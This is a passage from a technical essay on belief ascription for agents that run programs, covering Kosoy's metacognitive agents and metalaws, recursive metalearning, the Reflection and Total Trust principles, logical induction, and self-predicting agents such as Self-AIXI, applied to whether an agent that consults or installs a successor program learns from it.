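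Holding beliefs about programs lets the core of a metacognitive agent decide how to spend its computing time. An ordinary learning agent has a fixed set of hypotheses, and its designer has to leave out any that take too long to use. A metacognitive agent can consider the hypothesis that some part of the world behaves like a certain program, and then decide whether that program is worth running.

In one of Kosoy's examples, the world follows a program P₁ that is short but slow. The core can learn this from a few observations because the hypothesis is simple, but P₁'s answers arrive too late to be of much use. Another program, P₂, gives the same answers quickly but is very long, so the core would need a huge number of observations to learn directly that the world follows P₂. With enough spare computing time, it can use the envelope to learn that the two programs agree, and then act on P₂'s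 answers. Kosoy hopes to turn this into a general guarantee, in which the number of observations an agent needs depends on how complex the physical hypothesis is, and the number of test runs depends on how complex the mathematical one is.

The agent has learned something about programs, but an observer who saw it switch from P₁ to P₂ would have no reason to attribute new beliefs about the world to it.

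### Beliefs about outputs

Kosoy writes Γ for the set of candidate assignments of outputs to programs. If there were only two programs, each with an output of 0 or 1, Γ could have up to four members. Only one assignment, the ground truth τ*, gives every program its real output. The others are logically impossible, but the core can't rule them out without some computation. Consistency requirements can remove a few in advance. For example, if the second program runs the first and flips its answer, the two outputs must differ, which leaves two of the four assignments. Kosoy keeps these requirements weak because requirements strong enough to single out τ* would make learning intractable.

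In the simplest version, the core's beliefs about programs are a probability distribution θ over Γ. But no program can compute the whole of τ*, so no hypothesis the core can work with describes it completely. Kosoy therefore also lets a hypothesis be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) For example, a credal set might contain every distribution under which two programs are certain to give the same output. A core with this hypothesis believes that the programs agree, but has no view about what they output. The core judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

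The core can combine these beliefs with beliefs about the outside world. For each assignment γ, let e_γ be the environment the core would expect if γ were true. With a single distribution θ, the probability of γ together with a history h under policy π is

Pr(γ, h | π) = θ(γ) Pr(h | e_γ, π).

On the single-agent reading, O's beliefs have this form. Here θ gives the probability of each output of P, and e_γ gives the chance of rain for that output. When O runs P and sees S-rain, it discards the assignments in which P outputs S-dry and raises its probability of rain to 0.9.

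An observer who watched only the outside world would see O's forecast jump without any new evidence about the weather. Kosoy explains such jumps as the result of mathematical evidence that the agent received and the observer didn't see. O's beliefs about the physical world seem to change arbitrarily when considered alone, but its joint beliefs about programs and the world have changed by ordinary updating. McCarthy wanted ascribed beliefs to change for a reason, and we can give a reason for the change in O's forecast if we also ascribe beliefs about P to O.

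The core also needs a way to form beliefs about programs it hasn't run. Kosoy suggests building on research on how to learn automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if they can run it on chosen inputs and can also submit a guess and receive a counterexample when the guess is wrong. The envelope can provide the runs, but it can't provide counterexamples directly. If the core has to predict a series of outputs, however, it can keep its current guess until a prediction fails and use that failure as the counterexample.

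### The quoted prior

Kosoy thinks it may be more interesting to put all the core's beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The core then has the text of a program that samples possible worlds from some prior ζ, and the hypothesis that the actual world is a sample from ζ. To learn what ζ implies about tomorrow's weather, the core has to work out what the program outputs. It can therefore accept ζ while knowing only a few of its implications.

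The core can even quote the Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute. A machine that could look up the output of any program could sample from that prior. Each γ in Γ is a complete table of outputs, so it can replace the lookup. The core's beliefs about which γ is true then determine its beliefs about the world. If the world is computable, the core can describe it exactly, and all the core's remaining uncertainty is about computations.

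Kosoy developed metacognitive agents partly to deal with traps, which are changes that an agent can never undo. In her simplest example, action A leads permanently to one outcome and action B to another, and the environment determines which is better. The agent can't learn by trial and error which environment it is in, because it gets only one trial. Running a program is usually safer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats most programs as having no irreversible harmful side effects, so a core that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the best behaviour under ζ.

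Kosoy has also sketched a simpler model of how this could work. The envelope can quickly compute what ζ predicts after any given history, but finding the best policy under ζ would take too long. The core therefore looks for a coarser description of ζ, called a metahypothesis, that makes planning feasible. For example, ζ might cover a thousand possible maps of a marsh. By querying ζ about imagined walks, the core may discover that the gravel paths are safe on every map, and then use that fact to plan its route. After it has actually walked for a while, it can repeat the search using only the maps that remain possible, and may find a more useful description.

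An observer could ascribe to the agent either the thousand maps or the belief that gravel is safe. The belief about gravel is more useful for predicting where the agent will walk tomorrow. But if the core finds a better description next week, the agent's route may change without any new observations or any change in ζ. An observer who saw only the walks would then have to ascribe one belief after another. With access to the queries, the observer could instead ascribe a single prior whose consequences the agent was gradually discovering.

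### Regret and metalaws

Kosoy judges agents by their regret. Under a given hypothesis, a policy's regret is how much less expected utility it guarantees than the best policy does. When an agent acts over many rounds, low regret usually means that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. On this basis, Kosoy says an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact.

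For a metacognitive agent, the hypothesis has to cover programs as well as the world. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis a metalaw. A metalaw Λ gives, for each policy π, a credal set Λ(π) over pairs made up of an assignment γ and an infinite history, where the history includes all exchanges with the envelope. If V_Λ(π) is the lowest expected utility of π under any distribution in Λ(π), then

Regret(π, Λ) = max_π′ V_Λ(π′) − V_Λ(π).

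An ordinary law covers only the outside world. There are two natural ways to turn a metalaw into an ordinary law:

- Λ? ignores computations. It leaves out γ and the exchanges with the envelope, and keeps only what Λ implies about the outside world.
- Λ! assumes that the agent already knows every output. It conditions Λ on the ground truth τ* and then leaves out the envelope. (To condition a credal set on τ*, Kosoy takes the distributions in the set that make τ* most probable and conditions each of those.)

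An invented game of 100 rounds shows why the difference matters. Each round has its own program, whose output determines whether a prize worth 1 is behind the left or the right door. The core has no idea what any program will output. In 50 rounds, it can run the program in time, but the delay reduces the prize by 0.1. In the other 50, running the program would take years.

| Standard | Best policy | Guaranteed total |
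|---|---|---|
| Λ? | Toss a coin in every round | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Λ | Run the quick programs and toss a coin in the other rounds | 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 70 |
| Λ! | Choose the correct door in every round | 100 |

An agent that always tosses a coin has no regret under Λ?, but has a regret of 20 under Λ, because it could have run the quick programs. An agent that runs them has no regret under Λ, but still has a regret of 30 under Λ!, which it can't remove without the outputs of programs that take years to run.

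Kosoy concludes that low regret under Λ? is usually at least as easy to achieve as low regret under Λ, but is a much weaker requirement. Low regret under Λ! is much stronger and typically infeasible, since it leads back to idealised agents like AIXI. She notes that an ordinary law could in principle express the same requirement as Λ, but its form would be so peculiar that it seems impossible to guess without starting from metacognitive agents.

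Someone interpreting the agent has to choose between the same standards. An observer who assumed that the agent knew every output would see it choose the wrong door in about half of the slow rounds, and might conclude that it had false beliefs or didn't want the prize. An observer who ignored computations couldn't explain why the agent accepted the delay in the quick rounds. An observer who uses Λ can explain both the wrong choices and the delay by ascribing to the agent a desire for the prize and uncertainty about the programs.

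### Obeying a program without becoming it

Suppose that O, the core of a metacognitive agent, runs P and receives S. From then on, O uses the envelope at each step to compute what S would do, and does it. Kosoy doesn't discuss this case, but in her model O's policy hasn't changed, because the policy specified from the start what O would do after each possible output. S is a program on the envelope, and O learns what S would do the same way it learns any other program's output. An observer may still find it useful to say that S believes rain has a probability of 0.9. But to explain why O follows S, the observer has to ascribe a belief about S to O, for example that S makes good bets.

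These two beliefs lead to different predictions. Imagine that S-rain gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, whatever the weather has been. O gives a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that S-rain is right, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that S-rain knows nothing and rain has a probability of 0.5 each day. O's own probability of rain is therefore

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78,

and it follows S-rain's advice to buy a ticket for 0.7. If that day turns out dry, O's probability that S-rain is right falls to

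(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32.

O then assigns a probability of about 0.63 to rain the next day, so it refuses a second ticket priced at 0.7, although S-rain would buy one. If O had replaced its whole decision procedure with S-rain, leaving no core to check the advice, it would have bought the second ticket.

If the purchases stop, the observer has good evidence that O's beliefs still control what the agent does. If they continue, O may simply have trusted S-rain more. But after ten dry days in a row, O would still pay 0.7 only if it had initially given odds of about ten million to one in favor of S-rain being right.

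A core's policy could also be to obey S no matter what. This policy wouldn't change either, but the core would have high regret under any hypothesis in which S often gave bad advice that the core could have recognised. It is hard to see what beliefs about S an observer could usefully ascribe to such a core.

### Queries as evidence

People who try to infer goals from behaviour often ask whether having goals depends only on how a system behaves or also on how it produces that behaviour. ADAM, Kosoy's score for how agentic a policy is, seems purely behavioural, since it depends only on the policy. Kosoy argues that this changes once the agent has an envelope, because its policy then includes the programs it runs. Two systems can then behave identically in the outside world and still have different policies. She suggests that the policy now reflects, in a sense, the agent's "conscious thoughts".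 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds, more speculatively, that the model might apply to conscious reasoning in humans.

The observer therefore needs both a record of outward actions and what Kosoy calls the envelope semantics, which specify what the envelope computes for the agent. Kosoy suggests that a measure of agency might have to penalise complicated semantics. Without such a limit, an observer could perhaps interpret almost any physical process as a query about the weather. She also has to establish that the computations are physically run, which requires a separate theory. The semantics determine how much computing power the agent has, so she learns about another aspect of its intelligence.

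Queries can also help her tell consultation from installation. An agent that installs S and one that always obeys S no longer have the same policy once the policy includes all queries. The consulting core has to keep querying the envelope about what S would do, whereas after an installation S acts directly and any queries are its own.

An agent's choice of which programs to run is also evidence of its beliefs. An agent that must bet in an hour might have time to run either P or a rival program Q, but not both. If it wants only to bet well, running P suggests that it expects P's output to be more useful. This is the fee test with computing time in place of money, so it also works for systems that never spend money.

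However, queries don't remove the trade-off between beliefs and goals. The O that sees no link, but values money more when P's output matches the weather, will make the same queries as an O that believes in the link. An observer could also invent a goal of running exactly the programs the agent ran. She can exclude that goal by requiring utility to depend only on the outside world, but then she couldn't describe an agent that enjoys arithmetic.

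### Recursive metalearning

An agent that learns something about programs may be able to use it to learn faster, and then use what it learns next to learn faster still. Kosoy calls this recursive metalearning and offers it as a formal account of recursive self-improvement. It matters for O and S because it lets O benefit from a new prior it has computed while keeping control.

The construction starts with a program that represents a belief about other programs. The core may not know the program's output, so it may not know which belief the program represents. Kosoy therefore treats the belief as a function φ that gives a credal set φ(γ) over Γ for each assignment γ. The belief the program really represents is φ(τ*).

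The core needs a way to express the hypothesis that this belief is true, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose its current beliefs are a distribution θ over Γ. It can average the represented beliefs, using the probabilities in θ as weights:

F(θ) = E_{γ∼θ}[φ(γ)].

Since φ(γ) is a set, F(θ) is also a set of distributions. If the core accepts the represented belief, its own beliefs should be among them, so θ should be a member of F(θ). Although θ also determines F(θ), Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers functions that assign a set to each point, guarantees that at least one such θ exists. The solutions form a closed convex set, and therefore a credal set, which the core can use like any other hypothesis.

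We can apply this construction to the weather, although Kosoy doesn't. Suppose that the core believes the weather follows a program W, so that a forecast of rain is a belief about W's output. If P outputs S-rain, the represented belief is that P outputs S-rain for certain and that W outputs rain with probability 0.9. If P outputs S-dry, it is that P outputs S-dry for certain and that W outputs rain with probability 0.1. Let r be the core's probability that P outputs S-rain. The condition that θ is in F(θ) then requires these joint probabilities:

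| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| P outputs S-rain | 0.9r | 0.1r |
| P outputs S-dry | 0.1(1 − r) | 0.9(1 − r) |

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. With r = 0.5, the four probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, the same ones O has on the single-agent reading. So if O accepts whatever belief P represents, it has the conditional beliefs that this reading needs.

The result requires the represented belief to include P's own output. If the belief covers only W, the fixed-point condition requires only that the overall probability of rain be 0.1 + 0.8r. At r = 0.5, an O that gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25 satisfies this condition, even though it treats P and the weather as independent. O's forecast matches the average of the forecasts that P might represent, but this doesn't ensure that O follows any particular one.

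Recursive metalearning applies the same idea to priors. Let H be the class of hypotheses that the agent can learn, and C a measure of their complexity. For each hypothesis Θ in H, Kosoy assumes a prior ζ_Θ over refinements of Θ, which are more specific versions of it, and a program that represents this prior. The construction then produces a metahypothesis for Θ, roughly the claim that the belief given by ζ_Θ is true. An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

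1. It has a good enough bound on its regret for the hypotheses in H, where the bound may depend on their complexity.
2. For every Θ in H, the metahypothesis is also in H, and its complexity is at most f(C(Θ)), where f is a function that grows slowly enough, such as a polynomial.

For example, Θ might be the hypothesis that the outputs of a family of programs repeat in cycles, and ζ_Θ might favour short cycles. If Θ is true, an ordinary learner might discover that the outputs repeat but still search inefficiently for the cycle lengths. A recursively metalearning agent must also be able to learn to use ζ_Θ in its search. The metahypothesis also belongs to H, so it has its own metahypothesis, and this can continue. Kosoy's definition sets a standard for such agents, but she gives no algorithm that meets it.

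If S is a learner with the prior ζ_Θ, O can gain much of what it would gain by becoming S without changing its own policy. The single-agent reading may also become shorter to describe. It had the shorter description when O's expectations about P took few bits, and the hypothesis "the belief represented by this program is true" can be short even if the belief itself is very long.

Kosoy conjectures that any true hypothesis Θ about programs has a true refinement Ξ that the agent can't reach by conditioning Θ on any finite set of observations. This suggests that O can rarely have S's beliefs in explicit form from the start. Her earlier versions of the conjecture required only that Ξ settle something new, or infinitely many new things. Memorising one fact satisfies both requirements, because an agent that knows 2 + 2 = 4 also knows the output of every program of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output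 0; otherwise…". Kosoy thinks the final version is very probably true but hasn't proved it. If it is true, S may hold true beliefs that O can't derive from Θ and any finite number of test runs. O could still come to hold them if it had already given some weight to Ξ or to a program that represents it.

### Whether the model assumes its answer

On this account, O remains the believer when it follows S, but only because we have placed O in the core and S in the envelope. Real systems may not have a clear boundary between the two. An observer could count the envelope as part of the agent, so that running S is part of the agent's thinking. Or she could shrink the core to the few lines of code that pass S's choices to the agent's limbs. O would then be another program on the envelope, and the core would have no beliefs about the weather or about S.

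But the observer can't draw the boundary wherever she likes if she wants the core to be a good learner. A core that is just a few lines of code passing on S's choices will pass on bad ones too, so it can't have low regret when S is unreliable. If she instead treats the core and envelope as a single unit, she has to judge the agent by an ordinary law, and neither Λ? nor Λ! explained its behaviour in the game with the doors. For an agent that consults S, the boundary is more than a convention, because it helps her predict which programs the agent will run and when it will stop obeying S.

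This defence works only while the core persists. If O overwrites its own code with S, Kosoy's model doesn't describe the change from one core to another. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and so can't treat herself as indivisible and unchanging. She has to ask how she can be sure that she will change herself only in ways that help, without altering her original goals in undesirable ways. For a metacognitive agent, overwriting the core would be an event in the outside world, and a trap if it were irreversible. The assumption that most programs are harmless to run covers running S on the envelope, but not giving S control. Because the model assumes a core that persists, an observer can't use it to show that the original is still the believer after S is installed.

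Kosoy's exchange with Demski is the closest she comes to discussing an agent that adopts what it has computed. Demski suggested that a metacognitive agent could have hypotheses that consist only of trust in some computation X, and asked whether this would let it imitate any reasoner, including one that changes its beliefs just by thinking for longer. Kosoy was fairly sure that it would, but added that an agent that represented all its hypotheses this way would learn slowly and need too much computation. She thought it would do better to combine such black-box programs with hypotheses whose structure it could use. Demski had also warned that modelling another reasoner might take much more computation than reasoning in the same way. If so, an agent short of computing time would have a motive to install S rather than consult it, and the model doesn't cover installation.

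Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) take another approach, which avoids a fixed boundary between the agent and its world. They object that standard reinforcement learning treats an agent's policy as separate from its world. Other agents form beliefs about what the agent will do, so it has reason to model itself as part of that world, and in their framework it predicts its own actions along with its observations. They don't discuss O and S, but O's beliefs about what S would do after an installation could be part of O's predictions about itself, whichever side of a boundary S was on. These predictions still wouldn't show whether S's beliefs were also O's. O might be certain that S-rain will buy a ticket for 0.8 and think that the purchase will be a mistake.

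## When adopting a new procedure counts as learning

Whether S-rain's probabilities count as O's updated beliefs depends on what O thought of them before adopting them, not only on whether O predicted them. Philosophers have studied nearly the same question about people by asking whether someone who knows what she will believe tomorrow should already believe it today.

### The Reflection principle

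In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. Let Cr₀ stand for an agent's credences (its degrees of belief) now, and Cr₁ for its credences at some later time. Reflection requires that, for any proposition A and number r,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

An agent that obeys Reflection treats its later self as an expert. If it learned only that it will later give rain a credence of 0.9, it would give rain 0.9 now. On the single-agent reading, O does this, because its probability of rain is 0.9 given S-rain and 0.1 given S-dry. The O that sees no link between P and the weather violates Reflection, because its probability of rain is 0.5 given either.

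Reflection implies the weaker requirement that an agent's credence today equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Both versions of O meet this requirement if they think the two outputs are equally likely. It is more informative when O thinks one output is more likely. If O gives S-rain a probability of 0.8, it should already give rain a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If O's credence in rain stays at 0.5, it doesn't regard the installation as learning.

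Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets for the general case. Against an O that sees no link, they work like this:

1. Before O runs P, a bookmaker pays O 0.5 for a ticket, and O owes her 1 if it rains. The ticket is void, and O returns the money, unless P outputs S-rain.
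2. They also bet 0.2 at even odds on P's output. O wins if it is S-rain, and the bookmaker wins if it is S-dry.
3. If P outputs S-rain, the bookmaker sells the agent a rain ticket for 0.9.

If S-rain appears, the agent has sold a ticket for 0.5 and bought the same ticket back for 0.9. It loses 0.4 on the tickets and wins 0.2 on the side bet. If S-dry appears, it loses 0.2 on the side bet. So it loses 0.2 whatever P outputs and whatever the weather. In general the loss is d(r − n), where n is the agent's present credence in A given that it will later have credence r, and d is its probability of later having credence r. (If r is below n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.) The agent avoids this sure loss only if r = n, as Reflection requires.

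### A drug, a magician and a university

In David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to Reflection, which Briggs retells, an imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will take LSQ knows she will have this confidence, so under Reflection she should already be 99% confident that she can fly, which is absurd.

Christensen concluded that a Dutch book spread over time reveals only a conflict between earlier and later beliefs, which is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Applied to O and S, this comparison leads to the replacement reading. Briggs objects that nobody could plan or draw inferences if her earlier and later beliefs were as unrelated as two strangers' beliefs. Van Fraassen (1995) also replied to critics, this time without relying on Dutch books. Most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses,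 who knew that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.

Briggs's solution is to restrict the principle. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent has to obey Reflection only if it is certain of two things:

- It will update by conditionalization, which means that its new credence in A will equal its old credence in A given the evidence.
- Whatever it comes to accept as evidence will be true.

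Briggs derives Qualified Reflection from the probability axioms and some idealising assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own present credences. The principle does not apply to someone who expects to take LSQ, because she thinks the drug will either make her more confident than her evidence warrants or make her accept false evidence.

Another of Briggs's cases is closer to installing a successor. An agnostic is considering studying at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and she expects that studying there would make her a theist. Reflection doesn't apply if she thinks it would ruin her standards of evidence, but it can apply if she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence that she now misses. She might also expect some of each. O could have any of these attitudes to S. For example, it might expect S to read weather data better than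 O does but to be overconfident about the results.

Briggs's account can't cover an education that gives the student good reason to question conditionalization. So if O thinks S is better *because* S updates by a different rule, Qualified Reflection doesn't settle whether O should accept S's credences.

For mixed cases, Briggs subtracts the expected error:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r is how far the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% certain that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and that he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Your later credence will be 1, so D₁ is 0.05.

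This equation holds for every agent with coherent probabilities, because D_r is defined as the difference between the two credences. It therefore can't show that O is irrational, but the observer can use D_r to measure how far O is from fully accepting S-rain. D₀.₉ is 0 for an O that fully accepts S-rain, 0.2 for the O that would pay at most 0.2 to run P, and 0.4 for an O that sees no link.

If Reflection has exceptions, something must be wrong with the Dutch book argument for it. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by taking the bets that the agent's actual beliefs support and checking how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs. An agent that violates conditionalization loses in every world, while an agent that violates Reflection wins in some, because its suspicion that it will fail to conditionalize may be correct.

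So O isn't irrational to distrust P. But if it sees no link and installs S-rain anyway, its credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9 without anything it regards as evidence, which violates conditionalization. Briggs allows that an agent might reasonably choose to do this, for instance if LSQ had mind-expanding benefits that outweighed its effect on beliefs. O might likewise accept worse forecasts in return for a much faster procedure. An observer could then explain the installation by O's goals, but couldn't describe the new forecast as something O had learned.

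### Trust without exact agreement

Reflection also has a problem with experts who aren't sure of their own expertise, whom Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call modest in *Deference Done Better*. A successor could easily be modest. It might act on a probability of 0.9 without being certain that its own procedure supports 0.9. But on the supposition that S-rain is the successor, O is certain of S-rain's probabilities, while a modest S-rain is not. O therefore can't match all of S-rain's credences, so it can't satisfy Reflection.

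A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show this is too weak. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, and the expert always assigns the true one a probability of only 0.2. Someone who assigns 0.5 to each can satisfy New Reflection, even though the expert will choose the wrong side of any bet at even odds on *a* or *b*.

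They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, in every decision, that the expert's probabilities make the choice. A strategy σ selects an option for each set of probabilities the expert might have. The expert recommends σ if the selected option always maximises expected utility by the expert's own probabilities. If E_π is the expectation of the person who is deferring, their principle, which they call Value, requires that

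E_π(σ) ≥ E_π(a)

for every decision problem, every recommended strategy σ and every option a in that problem.

Their main result is that Value is equivalent to a principle about estimates, Total Trust. Let E(X) be the expert's estimate of a quantity X, whatever that estimate turns out to be. Total Trust requires that, for every X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Under Total Trust, if you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity X is at least t, your estimate should be at least t too. To see why Value requires this, suppose your estimate would be lower than t. Imagine a choice between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum just below t. The expert will choose X when its estimate is at least t, but in those cases you expect X to be worth less than the fixed sum, so you would rather take the sum yourself than let the expert choose. The longer proof in the other direction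 shows that if there is any decision you would rather not hand over, Total Trust fails for some quantity.

Total Trust allows more disagreement than Reflection. In another example from the paper, the expert gives *a* a probability of 0.9 if *a* is true, and gives *b* 0.8 and *a* 0.2 if *b* is true. You give each 0.5. You therefore expect the expert's credence in *a* to average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which differs from your own 0.5. But the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should be glad to let it decide.

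Dorst and colleagues conclude that a change of opinion is a genuine learning experience only if the earlier opinions defer to the later ones in this sense. They also show that Value rules out a Dutch book in which the payoffs of the options are fixed in advance and the agent can always decline to bet. Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every measure in a wide class. The class has to be wide because someone can expect an expert to do better on one popular measure, the Brier score, and still not trust the expert in any interesting sense.

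If S-rain and S-dry are certain about their own probabilities, Total Trust makes no difference to the running example, because Value and Reflection are equivalent for such immodest experts. Total Trust does make a difference when the successor is still working out what its own procedure implies. In that case, an observer can ascribe learning to O even though O and S don't agree exactly.

Value also assumes that the expert uses the other person's utilities. O may think that S makes excellent forecasts but refuse to install S because it would use them to pursue different goals.

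### Installing a successor for one task

We trust most experts on some questions but not others. Dorst and colleagues therefore define a local version of Value that covers only decisions whose payoffs depend on the answer to a particular question, such as whether it will rain. Local trust is weaker than Reflection even if the expert is immodest.

An online post on the same work, *local trust*, gives the example of Alice, a forecaster whose confidence in rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. You start with a 40% probability of rain. If you learn that Alice is *at least* 75% confident, your probability rises to 75%, but if you learn that she is *exactly* 75% confident, it rises only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. These figures are consistent if, for example, it always rains when Alice is 100% confident, and she is 75% confident five times as often as she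 is 100% confident, since (5 × 0.7 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.75.

Now suppose a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.72. You wouldn't buy it on your own opinion, but Alice would whenever she is at least 75% confident. Out of six such purchases, you expect her to be 75% confident in five, losing an average of 0.02 on each, and certain in one, gaining 0.28. The total gain is 0.18, so you do better by letting her decide.

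But suppose the ticket is void unless Alice is exactly 75% confident. She would still buy it for 0.72, and you would expect her to lose 0.02. The payoff now depends on Alice's credence as well as the rain, so local trust doesn't cover this bet.

If O trusts S as you trust Alice, it should prefer S's probabilities to its own for simple bets on rain. It shouldn't install S for every later decision, because some of them may depend on S's own state. S will also have to respond to evidence that neither of them has seen yet, and forecasting tomorrow's rain well doesn't do much to show that it will respond well. For a single task, the observer can treat S's estimates as O's working opinion about rain and continue to attribute everything else to O.

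Even for one task, O would rather consult S than install it. If you hear Alice's forecast before you decide, you can decline the ticket when she is 75% confident and buy it when she is certain. You then gain 0.28 over the six occasions instead of 0.18, so the power to overrule her is worth 0.10 to you. If you reflected her opinions exactly, that power would be worth nothing, because you would never use it. The observer can therefore also ask how much O would give up to keep a veto over S. If O would give up a lot, it regards S as an adviser with known faults.

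Dorst and colleagues conjecture that local trust and local Value are equivalent, as the global versions are, but they have proved only that local Value implies local trust.

### Learning from a computation

These principles describe learning only if O discovers something when P produces its output. An ideal reasoner who knows every program's output discovers nothing. If P outputs S-rain, it has always known that it would install S-rain, so under Reflection its probability of rain should have been 0.9 from the start. If it was 0.5, installing S-rain is like taking LSQ. An ideal reasoner therefore can't learn by installing P's output, which either leaves its beliefs unchanged or distorts them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, makes a similar point about AIXI, which has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad because its computing power is unlimited.

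O can learn from running P only because O is uncertain what P will output. The probability axioms that Briggs uses don't allow uncertainty about what a program outputs, so to apply Reflection or Total Trust to O, we have to treat both outputs as possible, as Kosoy does with her assignments of outputs to programs.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016, is another way to assign probabilities to statements that are already settled by logic. It works like a market in which the algorithm sets a daily price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement, and that price serves as the statement's probability. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell at these prices while a separate process gradually lists more theorems. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.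 If nine in ten programs in some family output 1 and the prices didn't reflect this, a simple trader could keep profiting. The prices must therefore come to reflect such patterns, often long before anyone could run all the programs.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Let q_n(φ) be the price of statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

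q_n(φ | q_m(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. (The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold p with a gradual one, which avoids paradoxes of self-reference.) This has the same one-sided form as Total Trust. If the inductor supposes that it will later be confident of φ, it is confident of φ now.

So an agent of this kind regards thinking for longer as a way of learning. If P continued O's own reasoning for another million steps, O could treat the result as its own later opinion. But the theorem is about later stages of the *same* algorithm, so it gives O no reason to trust an S that P found by some other method.

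In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy makes four criticisms of logical induction as a basis for a theory of agents:

- Its guarantees concern only beliefs, and she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals in the world.
- The guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates. The algorithm also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, whereas an agent should choose which programs to run.
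- In its present form, it doesn't take computational complexity into account.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

Without rates, O can't rely on the self-trust theorem when deciding whether to install a successor today. The last criticism matters even more for the choice between readings. A logical inductor never changes the way it learns, so its self-trust covers a case in which the single-agent reading is not in doubt.

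### Agents that predict their own choices

AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions, and it assumes that it will carry out its plan. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues removed this assumption in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It updates its beliefs about its policy by watching what it does, as an outsider might. After a history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

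Q(h, a) = the reward it expects if it does a now and then behaves as it predicts it will.

Self-AIXI therefore optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's if its own policy is among those it considers possible and it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the second condition means that even after its worst action, its performance would fall only slightly further short of the ideal than it does on average. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in some exotic cases.

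Wyeth objects that the second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example in which the assumption fails. An agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it would choose to swim, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from jumping in, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

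Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with an explicit one, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing its actions in the same way. He has since marked the resulting theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. It therefore remains unclear how much self-trust a self-predicting agent needs to act well.

Predicting its own actions helps an agent when something else might take control of them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms scrambles its choices. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. In the same way, O could predict how it would behave after installing S, whether it regarded S as an improved version of itself or as something like radiation damage.

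Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe embedded Bayesian agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. As a result, the agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, an agent playing a game against a copy of itself can infer from its own choice what the copy will do.

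In Self-AIXI, the two sets of beliefs update separately. If it notices that it has started buying rain tickets, it learns about its policy but not about the weather. An embedded Bayesian agent could give a high probability to universes in which P's output and the weather go together, so that buying the tickets would itself be a sign of rain. That is the link the single-agent reading ascribes to O. But it could also give a high probability to universes with no such link. (Wyeth argues that the two designs differ less than they seem to. If the agent can use reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that let programs predict one another without an infinite regress, separate beliefs amount to a starting bias that evidence can overcome.)

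Evidence may settle the question over time. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among those it considers possible. An agent that installed many successors, and could still judge them afterwards, would learn how often they were right, but one that permanently installed a single successor would have no such record to learn from.

Self-prediction therefore supports the single-agent reading only if the agent's beliefs about the world fit its predictions of what it will do. Otherwise, it only lets the agent predict its own mistakes.

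### How O would have treated other outputs

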